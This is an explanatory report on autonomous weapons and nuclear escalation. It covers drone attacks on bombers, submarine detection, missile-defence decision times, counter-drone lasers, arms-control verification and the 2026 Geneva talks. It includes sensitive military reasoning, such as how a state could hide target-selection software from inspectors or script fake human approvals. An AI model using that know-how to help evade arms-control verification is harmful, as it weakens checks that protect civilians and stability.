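In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* quotes the White House's wording and reports that China's official summary made the same point. This was the two countries' first such statement, but it created no legal duty and no way to check compliance.

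The Lima wording also covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. If an AI warning system falsely reported incoming missiles and a president ordered a launch in response, a person would still have made the decision.

Some national pledges go further. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. "Informing" plausibly includes warning. Britain and France made a similar joint pledge with the United States that year. These pledges are policy statements, so a later government can change them without breaking a treaty. Russia joined neither the joint pledge nor the Lima statement.

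In late 2025 the United Nations General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of putting AI into nuclear command systems. The resolution is not binding, and the United States and Russia voted against it.

President Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed military AI in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC they had agreed that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", and that humans should always be involved in military decisions it makes. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports both Bessent's account and that of Xinhua, China's state news agency. Xinhua reported, in a sentence that does not mention military decisions, that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control".

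Press reports of this agreement rely on Bessent's interview and quote no joint written text. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) reports that Trump also spoke of "joint guardrails" and that the White House had not answered a request for further comment by publication. Bessent doesn't mention nuclear weapons in the quoted remarks, although a nuclear launch is clearly a major military action. *Trump and Xi agree to restrict AI use in military operations* (Report, 2026) adds that, according to Bessent, the leaders also discussed how to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons, which is a separate subject.

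Bessent's wording is also weaker than the 2024 statement in one respect, because a person can be "involved" in a decision without controlling it. The officers in Perimeter's bunker, for example, are involved even if they see only what the system shows them and have orders to fire.

The two governments had made more practical plans at a summit in Washington in September 2026. They agreed to set up a channel for incidents involving AI and to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. A government that had lost contact with a nuclear-armed drone could use such a channel to warn the other side before the drone arrived. Russia, the country known to be building such a drone, is not part of the arrangement.

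## Can autonomous non-nuclear weapons raise the risk of nuclear war?

A non-nuclear weapon can raise the risk of nuclear war if it threatens the forces a country would use to retaliate, or the radars, satellites and command posts that those forces need. A government that expects to lose its nuclear weapons may fire them early. Ukraine's drones destroyed 11 Russian bombers in June 2025, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. An attack on submarines, warning satellites or command posts would probably be more dangerous, because it could make a government doubt that it could retaliate at all.

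### How a conventional attack threatens a nuclear force

A country can deter a nuclear attack only if enough of its weapons would survive one. Johnson (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence*, describes how swarms of autonomous drones could put that survival in doubt by searching for mobile missile launchers, jamming or destroying warning radars, hunting submarines, or wearing down air defences before a larger attack. A weaker nuclear power might then face what strategists call a "use them or lose them" choice.

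| Target | Possible conventional threat | What the owner might fear |
|---|---|---|
| Bombers | Drones hidden near the airfield | Losing aircraft parked in the open |
| Mobile missile launchers | Drones that search roads and forests | Losing missiles whose only protection is concealment |
| Missile submarines | Uncrewed vessels with sonar | Losing the weapons most likely to survive a first strike |
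| Warning radars and satellites | Drones, lasers or interceptors in orbit | Failing to see a nuclear attack |
| Command posts and antennas | Drones and cruise missiles | Being unable to order retaliation |

The attacker may not intend to threaten nuclear forces. In May 2024 Ukrainian drones damaged a radar at Armavir in southern Russia. Ukraine saw the radar as part of Russia's war against it, but Russia also uses the radar to detect nuclear missiles. American officials told Kyiv they were worried.

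### Operation Spiderweb

On 1 June 2025, trucks near several Russian air bases released small FPV drones, which flew at bombers parked in the open. Ukraine's security service, the SBU, had spent 18 months preparing the operation and smuggled the drones and explosives into Russia. According to Janes' *Operation Spiderweb* (2025), the SBU took 117 drones to places near five bases, but the munitions meant for one, Ukrainka, exploded on the way.

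The pilots used ArduPilot, a free autopilot program popular with hobbyists, and could control the drones from far away over mobile phone networks. The SBU said that some drones lost their signal and continued along a preplanned route using AI. Their warheads went off on contact with "a specifically designated target".

Flying a set route is only navigation. Chatham House's *Ukraine’s Operation Spider’s Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025) cites reports that Ukraine also trained software on old Russian aircraft in museums, so that the drones would hit the aircraft's weak spots. If people had assigned an aircraft to each drone, the software was used for terminal guidance. There is no public evidence that any drone chose between aircraft by itself, though software that recognises bombers would be a large step towards that.

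*June 1, 2025*, by the Security Service of Ukraine (SBU), claims that the attack destroyed 41 aircraft. Janes compared videos with satellite images and confirmed that 12 were destroyed (seven Tu-95MS bombers, four Tu-22M3 bombers and a transport plane) and two were damaged, with eight others possibly damaged. The SBU also said it had struck 34 per cent of Russia's strategic cruise missile carriers, but a struck aircraft may be repairable.

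Russia's defence ministry said it had repelled the attacks in three regions but admitted that aircraft had caught fire at two bases. Five days later Russia fired more than 400 drones and about 40 missiles at Ukraine, which the ministry called a response to Ukrainian "terrorist acts". Russia did not use nuclear weapons.

This restraint matters because Russia's nuclear policy, revised in November 2024, allows it to use nuclear weapons if an attack on military sites would disrupt its nuclear forces' ability to respond. Russian leaders could have argued that Spiderweb met this condition.

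But Russia was never close to losing its deterrent. Most of its deployed nuclear warheads are on land-based missiles and submarines, which the drones did not attack. Ukraine also has no nuclear weapons, so Russian leaders had no reason to think that a nuclear first strike would follow. They might have feared one if NATO had destroyed the same bombers.

Ukraine has continued to attack the bombers. The Daily Beast's *Putin Humiliated as His Irreplaceable Bombers Go Up in Flames* reports that strikes on the Engels-2 base in July and August 2026 put two more Tu-95s out of action. By then, the open-source monitoring group Oryx had counted 11 Tu-95s permanently lost, according to Antena 3's *De ceva vreme, Ucraina distruge „discret” flota de bombardiere strategice ale Rusiei*. Russia has built no new Tu-95s since 1992.

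Russia responded by moving bombers out of reach of most Ukrainian drones. Satellite images from 11 September showed 39 Tu-95s and 11 newer Tu-160s at Ukrainka, in Russia's far east. But 50 bombers at one base would be a tempting target for an enemy that could reach it.

Spiderweb therefore weakens the claim that any attack on nuclear-capable forces quickly leads to nuclear war. It is not evidence of how a government would respond if it feared losing its whole deterrent. It also shows that an attacker can bring cheap drones within range of a nuclear force without being noticed. A country with only a few bases has more reason to fear this than Russia does.

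### Could autonomous vessels find missile submarines?

Submarines carrying nuclear missiles are hard to destroy because they are hard to find. Some specialists think large numbers of uncrewed vessels could make them easier to find. Johnson cites three objections: small sensors are unlikely to detect deeply submerged submarines reliably, batteries limit how far drones can travel, and the oceans are enormous.

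Suppose, with invented figures, that a submarine patrols somewhere in 10 million square kilometres of ocean and that an underwater drone can detect it from 5 km away. Each drone covers about 79 square kilometres, so watching the whole area at once would take about 127,000 drones. But if the submarine has to pass through a strait 60 km wide, six drones in a line could cover the strait.

A searcher might not need to watch the whole ocean. John Gower, a retired British rear admiral whom Johnson quotes, thinks a fairly even spread of sensors could make a search of the open ocean viable. Drones could also wait outside a port. Following a submarine is harder than finding it. If the submarine moves at 9 km/h and the drone at 2 km/h, the submarine will leave the drone's 5 km detection range in about 43 minutes.

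Faster uncrewed ships exist, including the American Sea Hunter, designed to track submarines from the surface. However, the submarine's navy can see such a ship and send its own vessels to obstruct it.

An attacker planning a first strike would also have to find every submarine at about the same time. If it had an independent 50 per cent chance of finding each one, it would have about a 6 per cent chance (0.5⁴) of finding them all when four were on patrol, and a 50 per cent chance when only one was. Better detection is therefore a greater threat to Britain and France, which each keep at least one submarine on patrol, than to the United States, which keeps more at sea.

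No navy has publicly demonstrated that it can track missile submarines with autonomous vessels. In 2020, some of the experts Johnson cites expected a reliable system to take at least a decade. He argues that the belief that submarines are vulnerable could be destabilising even if the technology doesn't work. This is plausible, but a government worried about its submarines can also respond by keeping more of them at sea or making them quieter.

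A more immediate danger is an accidental encounter. In a conventional war, a navy might send autonomous vessels to sink the submarines that threaten its ships. If the vessels misidentified a missile submarine on sonar as an attack submarine, the navy would unintentionally destroy part of the enemy's nuclear deterrent.

### The seconds available for missile defence

A long-range missile is easiest to see while its engines are burning, before it releases its warheads and any decoys. The planned American Golden Dome programme would put interceptors in orbit to ram missiles during this boost phase.

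A defence has very little time to intercept a missile while its engines are burning. Frederick Lamb (2026), in *The "Golden Dome"*, says that a solid-fuel missile's engines typically burn for about 170 seconds, but a missile launched from the nearest Russian base could burn for only 150 seconds and still reach Seattle. The defence probably couldn't fire for the first 45 seconds, even automatically. It would usually need another 30 seconds to establish that the rocket was a missile on an attack path. An interceptor would then have 75 seconds to reach it.

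Taking longer to decide also requires more interceptors, because each has less time to travel and so can defend a smaller area. *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (Stein, Lewis and Lair, 2026) estimates an interceptor's reach by multiplying its speed by the time left. The table applies this method to a missile that burns for 180 seconds and an interceptor that travels at 4 km per second. For simplicity, it ignores the size of the area from which the enemy launches.

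| Delay before the interceptor fires | Time left | Reach | Interceptors needed, relative to a 15-second delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds | 165 seconds | 660 km | 1.0 |
| 30 seconds | 150 seconds | 600 km | 1.2 |
| 45 seconds | 135 seconds | 540 km | 1.5 |
| 75 seconds | 105 seconds | 420 km | 2.5 |

Allowing time for a human decision is therefore expensive. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that 7,800 satellites could stop ten missiles, at a cost of $720 billion over two decades, according to DefenseScoop (2026). Lamb estimates that 40,000 would be needed if the defence takes 30 seconds to assess the attack. Stein and colleagues infer that the budget office assumed a delay of about 15 seconds, which they say would leave "functionally no decision time" and could lead the system to attack peaceful space launches. The two estimates probably differ in other assumptions too.

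An enemy can make the problem worse by building missiles that burn faster. If a missile burned for only 100 seconds, waiting 45 seconds instead of 15 would multiply the number of interceptors needed by 2.4.

The Pentagon has not published how much of Golden Dome's decision-making it will leave to people. Its briefing slides from August 2025 included an "AI-Enabled Fire Control Concept", according to Defense One's *New Golden Dome details emerge from industry day* (2025). Dan Wald, who works on AI at the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton, described moving from human approval to human supervision, with two people doing the work of a dozen. *Golden Dome requires fully autonomous battle management, former DOD official says* (Sherman, 2025) reports that Lisa Porter, a former Pentagon official, went further, arguing that the system must make decisions without human input.

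General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, told senators in April 2026 that he planned to automate the network, use AI to improve its firing decisions, and have a first operational capability by summer 2028. The first large tests checked the software and the links between sensors and weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026). Guetlein has said the Pentagon won't build the interceptors if they cost too much, so they may never enter service.

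China is also developing this technology. In October 2026, a Chinese satellite fired a projectile at a missile launched from Earth, according to a Reuters investigation carried by The Korea Times, *China fired satellite weapon at missile in unprecedented space test, sources say* (2026). It is unclear whether the projectile hit the missile or how much of the attack was automatic.

### Would automatic missile defence make nuclear war more likely?

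An automatic interceptor fired by mistake is much less dangerous than a nuclear missile fired by mistake, but it could still start a crisis. If an American interceptor destroyed a Chinese rocket carrying astronauts, China would see this as a peacetime attack on its citizens. Governments could reduce this risk by announcing launches in advance, so that the software could check each rocket against a list, but the list wouldn't include secret military launches.

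Even a successful interception could cause harm. Stein and colleagues point out that destroying a missile's engines may leave its warhead intact. The warhead would then fall short of its target and could explode in another country.

A larger concern is that a defence too weak to stop a full attack might still stop a weakened one. A system that can destroy ten missiles is nearly useless against several hundred. But if the United States first destroyed most of an enemy's missiles on the ground, it might be able to intercept the few that survived. An enemy that feared this would have a reason to build more missiles, attack the interceptors early in a crisis, or launch before it lost its forces. Russia developed the Poseidon nuclear torpedo partly because of this kind of fear.

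Marc Berkowitz, an assistant secretary of defense, rejected this reasoning when Senator Angus King asked why deterrence was no longer enough. According to the Senate Armed Services Committee's hearing transcript, *To Receive Testimony on the Department of Defense Missile Defense Activities* (2026), he said that stability should not depend on Americans being vulnerable, and that Russia and China object to American defences while building their own.

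Berkowitz also said that Golden Dome would protect against accidental and unauthorised launches, which is one of the best arguments for it. A president who trusted the system to stop a single stray missile would have less reason to retaliate before learning what had happened. But the system would also make rivals less confident in their own deterrents, and they are likely to respond before anyone knows how well it works.

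### High-power lasers and microwaves

A laser beam reaches a nearby drone almost instantly, but a low-power laser has to stay on the same spot until it burns through. The American LOCUST, a 20-kilowatt laser for use against small drones, can keep firing cheaply as long as it has power and cooling, but it can attack only one target at a time (Trevithick, 2026, *This Is The LOCUST Laser That Reportedly Prompted Closing El Paso’s Airspace*). Such lasers typically have a range of a few miles, and smoke, dust and bad weather weaken the beam.

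A laser's many shots don't help if it has no time to fire them. Suppose 100 drones approach at 100 km/h and the laser can hit them from 5 km away, which gives it three minutes. If it needs five seconds to burn each drone and two to switch to the next, it can destroy 25. If an operator also takes five seconds to check each target, it can destroy only 15.

This is why armed forces want to automate lasers. Seapower describes research at the US Naval Postgraduate School that uses AI to classify a drone, work out which way it is facing, choose where to aim and keep the beam there. AeroVironment advertises that its LOCUST laser tracks targets automatically and switches between them rapidly, with an operator at the controls.

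High-power microwaves disrupt or damage electronics and can affect every drone in a wide beam at once. Epirus, an American manufacturer, said in 2025 that a single pulse from its weapon had disabled 49 drones in a demonstration. Such a weapon is aimed at an area of sky rather than at individual drones, so friendly or civilian equipment inside the beam may also fail.

A crew with eight missiles has to save them for real threats, but laser shots are cheap, so a laser crew has less reason to hold fire and can shoot at anything doubtful. Running out of ammunition might also no longer stop an exchange between automatic weapons before people could intervene. Lasers have a short range, so this danger is limited to places where rival forces are already close.

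Microwave and laser weapons may also leave little evidence of who used them. A missile leaves fragments, but a radar damaged by microwaves might look as if it had an electrical fault. If the radar is part of a nuclear warning system, its owner may have to decide whether an attack has begun without knowing what caused the damage.

### The Texas misidentifications

American personnel twice fired an anti-drone laser at the wrong target in Texas in February 2026. Near El Paso, Customs and Border Protection (CBP) officers fired a LOCUST laser borrowed from the Army at what they believed was a drug cartel's drone. A US official told NPR that it appeared to have been a party balloon (Michigan Public, 2026).

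Accounts differ on what the laser hit in the El Paso incident. Funk and Toropin (2026), in *Our heads are exploding*, report that it hit nothing, while DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, FAA sign safety agreement over counter-drone laser* (2026) reports that it shot down Mylar balloons. The Trump administration publicly blamed a cartel drone for the temporary airspace closure.

About two weeks later, soldiers near Fort Hancock used a LOCUST to shoot down a small CBP drone. CBP had not told the military task force on the border that it was flying the drone there. *Drone That LOCUST Laser Shot Down On Border Was Small* (Altman and Newdick, 2026) quotes a joint statement in which officials called the drone "seemingly threatening".

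No report suggests that the laser selected either target. People decided to fire, so these incidents are evidence of poor identification and coordination, like the Patriot shootdowns of 2003. Software that recognised balloons might have prevented the first incident, but preventing the second would have required CBP to share its flight plans.

Automation has made the laser safer in one respect. In tests in March, automatic controls stopped it from firing when they detected signals from passenger aircraft, and once shut it off because a plane was approaching an airport miles away. These controls wouldn't protect a balloon or drone that transmits no signal.

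Commanders are also under pressure to fire sooner. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the defense secretary ordered officials in November to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone weapons as a "risk of inaction". The order could help protect bases, but it also gives officials a reason to approve doubtful requests.

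### Dazzling a warning satellite

A laser beam that misses a drone, or passes through after destroying it, continues into the sky. An official who tests counter-drone weapons for US Northern Command said such a beam might affect aircraft or passing satellites (Altman, 2026, *Airspace Closure Over Laser Weapon Use A Glaring Example*).

Blinding a satellite's sensor takes much less power than destroying the satellite. Many early-warning satellites orbit about 36,000 km above the Earth. A 20-kilowatt laser beam that had spread to a width of 1 km at that distance would be only about one fifty-thousandth as strong as sunlight. But the satellite's telescope concentrates light onto a detector built to pick up the heat of distant rockets, so a beam of the right wavelength could overwhelm it for a while. An ordinary anti-drone laser might have no effect, because filters block many wavelengths.

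A deliberate attack with a purpose-built laser is more worrying. A country planning a nuclear strike would have good reason to blind its enemy's satellites first, so leaders whose satellite was blinded might assume that missiles were coming. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review listed attacks on warning systems among the non-nuclear attacks that might lead to a nuclear response.

Natural events and accidents can look like attacks. In late 1975, intense infrared light from the Soviet Union reached the sensors of American satellites, including an early-warning satellite, and press reports suggested a laser attack. The Pentagon concluded that the light came from burning gas pipelines. It had time to investigate because there was no crisis, and the satellites kept working.

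Autonomy adds to the risk if a laser follows drones across the sky without checking whether a satellite lies behind them. A US military office warns laser operators when a satellite could be at risk, and engineers could build the same check into the weapon. This would work for satellites with known orbits, but not for those whose owners keep their positions secret.

### Hypersonic missiles that choose targets in flight

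Hypersonic missiles can manoeuvre, unlike most ballistic missile warheads. A defender can therefore see one coming without knowing where it will land. A missile flying towards a naval base might turn towards a command post 200 km away.

A moving target gives designers a reason to let the missile make the final choice of target. An aircraft carrier travelling at 30 knots can move almost 14 km during a 15-minute flight, so the missile needs either updates on the carrier's position or its own sensor. At 2 km per second, a missile that first detects ships from 50 km away has 25 seconds to identify the carrier and steer into it. A remote operator would have little time to help, and the heat around the missile can disrupt its sensors and communications.

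Anti-ship missiles have selected their own targets for decades, at speeds below hypersonic. There is no public evidence that any hypersonic missile in service searches for its own targets on land. If one did, its owner could not truthfully tell the other side what it would hit, and so could not calm a crisis with a promise such as "this missile is not aimed at your capital."

A fast, accurate conventional missile could also threaten nuclear forces directly, since it might destroy a launcher or command post before the owner could move it. Autonomous target selection would matter most against mobile launchers, because the missile could find one that had moved since the missile was fired.

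### Telling nuclear from conventional weapons

Many missiles and aircraft can carry either a nuclear or a conventional weapon, and radar can't tell which is on board. Mediafax's *Rusia atacă masiv Ucraina după lovitura asupra Podului Crimeei* reports that Russia launched Tu-160 bombers, which can carry either, when it attacked Ukraine in November 2026. Flights by MiG-31s often set off air-raid alerts across Ukraine. These aircraft launch Kinzhal hypersonic missiles, which can also carry a nuclear warhead.

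Russia has used such missiles against Ukraine for years without anyone responding as if they were nuclear. Almost every earlier missile was conventional, which is strong evidence that the next one will be too. Ukraine also had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with if it mistook a conventional missile for a nuclear one. In a war between two nuclear powers, the first such missile would be much harder to interpret.

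Governments can reduce this uncertainty by warning each other. In November 2024, Russia notified the United States about 30 minutes before it fired an Oreshnik, a new missile that can carry nuclear warheads, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. An autonomous weapon that launched in response to an attack might leave no time for a warning, unless its owner had automated the warning too.

Autonomous weapons can also destroy nuclear missiles because they cannot tell them apart from conventional ones. China's DF-26 missile can carry either kind of warhead, and its launcher looks the same with both. As an invented example, suppose 20 of these launchers are hidden in a forest and five have nuclear warheads. If autonomous drones destroy six launchers at random, there is an 87 per cent chance that they hit at least one of the nuclear ones. This could happen even if every drone correctly recognised its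 target as a DF-26 launcher and stayed within its operating limits.

A pilot watching the video could not tell nuclear launchers from conventional ones either. But a pilot who unexpectedly found a convoy with heavy security could ask a superior before attacking, while a drone out of contact would go ahead with the attack. The drone's commander could lower the risk by keeping it away from areas where nuclear launchers operate, if the enemy kept its nuclear and conventional missiles apart and intelligence staff knew where each type was.

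## Can states limit a capability that is mostly software?

States can agree to limit autonomous target selection, but they have no reliable way to check beforehand whether a weapon has it. Inspectors can count missiles, but a drone that waits for its pilot to pick a target can look exactly like one that picks its own. Rules about how armed forces use such weapons are easier to check, because attacks leave evidence. In November 2026, governments meeting in Geneva gave themselves two more years to develop rules and did not decide whether those rules would be binding.

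### What inspectors can see

Nuclear arms treaties between Washington and Moscow relied on missiles, silos and bombers being large and slow to build. Under New START, which expired in February 2026, each country declared its launchers and could conduct up to 18 inspections a year. To cheat on a large scale, a government would have had to hide missiles for years.

A government may be able to hide prohibited software from inspectors if it has an hour's notice of their visit. Suppose it declares 10,000 drones that can steer themselves onto a target but not choose one, and secretly loads target-selection software onto 100 of them. Inspectors who examine 50 drones at random, without warning, have about a 40 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 100 (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). With an hour's notice, the government's technicians can restore the permitted software before the inspectors arrive and reload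 the target-selection software after they leave.

Armed forces also have good reason to keep inspectors away from their software, because an enemy who learns what a detector looks for can build better decoys. In September 2026 Turkey, a major drone exporter, told the Geneva experts that nothing in their report should require states to share source code or training data, according to an automatically generated United Nations transcript.

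A ban on the hardware would be easier to verify, since a drone without an onboard computer can't recognise anything. But it would also prohibit terminal guidance, which Ukraine and Russia both use to get past jamming. Neither is likely to give that up during the war.

### Sealed records of each attack

Altmann and Sauer proposed investigating attacks instead of inspecting weapons. The weapon's owner would keep a sealed record of the sensor data and human commands behind each attack. If another government alleged that a weapon had chosen its own target, investigators could open the record and see whether a person had chosen the target.

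The owner could keep its recordings secret unless a dispute arose. A standard program can turn a recording into a short code, called a hash, which changes completely if anyone alters even one frame. The owner would keep the recording and immediately send the hash to an international body. In a dispute, investigators would compute the hash again from the recording and compare it with the one the owner had sent.

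The recordings would need little storage. Ten minutes of compressed video takes up about 150 megabytes, so a thousand attacks a day would produce about 150 gigabytes, which fits on a memory card. The thousand hashes would take up less space than one photograph.

If only the owner holds the recording, it could lose an embarrassing one and blame a technical fault. If an international body holds the recordings, a leak or a hack would expose a whole army's tactics. The treaty can avoid both problems by leaving the recording with the owner, giving the international body only the hash, and treating a missing recording as a violation.

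A hash proves that nobody changed the recording after it was sealed, but the recording may already have been false. A government could program its control stations to add a human "approve" command to every attack, or order operators to approve attacks without looking at them. It could also edit the file before computing the hash. A deadline of a few minutes for producing the hash would make editing harder, and a tamper-resistant chip could sign each command as the operator gives it, but the government under suspicion would probably have built the chip.

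Investigators could check approval records for signs of fabrication. If a person had checked 500 targets, the approval times would vary and the person would have rejected some proposals. If every approval came exactly two seconds after the software's proposal, investigators could reasonably suspect a script. A careful government could imitate human delays, but it would have to keep its operators and programmers quiet.

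Most small attack drones explode on their targets and destroy any recording on board, but the control station keeps everything the drone sent before it lost contact. For a drone with terminal guidance, this is enough to show that a person chose the target, because the station will have recorded the pilot marking it. If a drone lost contact before anyone had marked a target, the station's recording can't establish what happened next, and this is when the drone is most likely to have chosen its own target.

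A treaty could require a weapon's owner to prove that a person chose the target. An army could then attack after losing contact with the weapon only if it had recorded the choice beforehand. Armies that want autonomous target selection because of jamming would object to such a strict rule. Without it, the records would be least useful for attacks made after contact is lost, which are the ones that most need checking.

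The system also depends on knowing whose weapon was used. If two armies fly drones built from the same parts, each can deny an attack, and neither will have submitted a hash for it. Sealed records would therefore work best between governments that want to prove their restraint, and in inquiries that can take months.

Governments show little sign of adopting such a system soon. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) says that the experts' September report left out earlier references to traceability, predictability, reliability and explainability, and that Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on weakening the text. Sealed records would provide traceability, the ability to reconstruct how an attack came about.

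### What each kind of limit could stop

| Limit | What it could prevent | Main way around it |
|---|---|---|
| Rules on use | Autonomous attacks in towns or over long periods | Deny that the weapon chose the target |
| Ban on unpredictable weapons | Weapons whose owners can't foresee what they will hit | Claim that tests were good enough |
| Ban on targeting people | Drones that hunt individual soldiers or civilians | Target the vehicles people use |
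| Export controls | Cheap supplies of suitable computers and sensors | Buy through other countries |
| Suppliers' conditions | Use of a particular company's AI | Change supplier |
| Agreement on incidents | Clashes between patrols in peacetime | Ignore it in a crisis |
| Nuclear forces kept off target lists | Accidental attacks on a nuclear deterrent | Secretly change the list |

Rules on use suit an add-on better than bans on particular types of weapon. A treaty banning autonomous attacks in inhabited areas would cover both a purpose-built munition and a hobby drone with a fifty-dollar module. Investigators can establish where an attack took place, but they may not be able to prove that software chose the target. Wreckage can help, as the missing antennas and the code recovered after the Zaporizhzhia attacks show.

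The Red Cross wants governments to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people directly, and to restrict the rest, according to Anews. A ban on unpredictable weapons would have to specify what counts as predictable, and a weapon's predictability depends on where a commander sends it as well as on its software. The experts kept a weaker requirement in September. Their chair, quoted in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* (another automatic transcript), said it must be possible to understand a weapon's use and expected effects in different circumstances.

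A ban on targeting people is clearer, but investigators could have trouble applying it to recovered software. A drone may need to recognise people in order to avoid them, so "person" in its list of object classes could mean either a target or something to avoid, and a single setting may determine which. The ban would also allow attacks on occupied trucks. It would still protect someone walking across a field, who can easily be misidentified as a soldier in images from a cheap camera.

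### Export controls on small computers

The Jetson Orin computers in Russian drones show how hard it is to control general-purpose electronics. The United States has restricted sales of such chips to Russia since 2022, but anyone can buy one elsewhere and send it on. Even at 100 grams each, 50,000 of them would weigh five tonnes, less than one lorry load.

Controls can still raise the price of the computer. If smuggling added $250 to its cost, the price of a $448 drone would rise by more than half, and an army might buy more piloted drones instead. The same increase would make little difference to the price of a cruise missile. A manufacturer that can't get an advanced chip may also be able to use a simpler one, since the whole Ukrainian TFL-1 module costs less than $100.

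Specialised sensors are easier to control because fewer companies make them and fewer civilians need them. Many governments already restrict exports of thermal cameras that produce more than nine images a second. Cameras at or below that rate are too slow to steer a weapon onto a fast-moving target. However, China and Ukraine make their own thermal cameras, so such rules would mainly affect armed groups and countries without an electronics industry.

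Armed groups may be the best reason to have these controls. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against autonomous weapons, told NPR that individuals and criminal groups can easily buy or build these weapons. A government can pay smugglers' prices for years, but a small group may give up or get caught. Serial numbers on recovered computers also help investigators find the distributors who supplied them.

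### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Companies can attach their own conditions to the AI they sell. In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted to use Claude, the AI model made by the American company Anthropic, for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, which it said current models weren't reliable enough to run.

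On 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that could endanger military systems. Within hours, Anthropic's competitor OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon.

Anthropic sued in March, and later that month a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures. In April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a designation made under a separate law while it considered the case. Neither ruling was final.

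The Pentagon reasonably argued that elected officials and the law should determine how the armed forces fight, and that a commander can't depend on a tool whose maker might withdraw it. Anthropic could reply that a manufacturer knows its product's weaknesses and shouldn't have to sell it for a task the product is likely to get wrong. The two positions conflict less if the company only refuses to sell for a particular use and the government is free to buy elsewhere. But then one company's refusal limits an army only if its competitors refuse too.

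Such conditions would have little effect on small drones in any case. Claude runs in data centres, while an FPV drone uses a small recognition program that engineers can download and retrain. A supplier's refusal would matter more for a command network in which a large model reads reports from many sensors and chooses targets for ordinary artillery.

### Rules for encounters between machines

Some agreements could reduce the risk of escalation without limiting what a weapon can do. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which required their ships to keep clear of each other, banned simulated attacks, and set up yearly meetings between the two navies. It did not limit either side's fleet. In 2021 Horowitz and Scharre suggested a similar agreement for incidents involving autonomous systems.

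Such an agreement could require armed drone boats to identify themselves as uncrewed, keep a minimum distance from other navies' vessels, and wait for human approval before returning fire. Two boats heading toward each other, each at 30 km/h, take two minutes to close a 2 km gap. A supervisor who needs 30 seconds to understand a warning would have time to turn one around if the radio link works.

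The minimum distance is also easy to verify, because each navy can measure it on its own radar at every encounter without access to the other's software. The rule on human approval is much harder to check, though a navy whose boats always respond within two seconds would struggle to claim that a person had approved each response.

The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement didn't stop every clash. In February 1988, Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ships in the Black Sea. Nobody fired, and the two navies already had a regular way to discuss what had happened. An agreement on autonomous weapons would help in a similar way if both governments wanted to avoid a fight, but it would do little if one of them wanted an excuse to start one.

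Hotlines have the same weakness. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to a channel for AI incidents, but it will help only if someone answers and has the authority to explain what a weapon was doing.

A government can also keep its autonomous weapons away from an enemy's nuclear forces without an agreement. Programmers can leave missile submarines and warning radars out of the target profile, and commanders can exclude the areas where nuclear launchers operate. However, excluding an area gives the enemy a safe place for its conventional launchers, and the enemy can't confirm that the exclusion exists. Still, a government that fears nuclear retaliation has its own reason to keep the exclusion in place.

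### The Geneva conference of November 2026

From 16 to 21 November 2026, the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met for a review conference, which happens every five years. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed to build on the experts' September report by starting negotiations on binding rules and finishing them within a year.

Any country can block a decision because the convention works by consensus. On the opening day, Russia held up the agenda by demanding, without support from any other state, that observers speak only at the end of the session, according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*. Much of the week's work then took place in private. The United States proposed spending five years on non-binding guidelines.

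The conference ended early on Saturday with a compromise. The expert group will spend 2027 and 2028 developing an instrument on how the law of war applies to these weapons, along with other possible measures, and will recommend in 2028 whether the instrument should be binding, according to Anews. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on a weaker verb, Yeni Şafak reports, citing the Swiss broadcaster RTS. The conference president, Julien Thöni, said the work would clarify which weapons states can prohibit under existing law and which they can only regulate.

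The 2021 review conference gave the experts ten days in 2022 to consider proposals and "possible measures", as Human Rights Watch reported at the time. The new mandate goes further and requires them to produce an instrument and take a position on its legal form. But they have to agree by consensus, so the countries that prevented binding rules in 2026 can do so again in 2028.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement", but acknowledged that Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding agreement by the end of the year. The Red Cross regretted the lack of a mandate to negotiate one. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots called the outcome a "watered-down mandate", and Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said that technology was moving faster than diplomacy (Los Angeles Times, *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*,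 2026).

Support for binding rules has grown since 2021, when about 40 countries called for new law. By September 2026, 76 countries supported negotiations on binding rules, including 70 of the convention's 128 parties, and Stop Killer Robots counted more than 95 supporters of a treaty during the November conference. The previous month, 163 states had backed a UN General Assembly resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument, but a government could vote for the resolution and still want the instrument to be voluntary.

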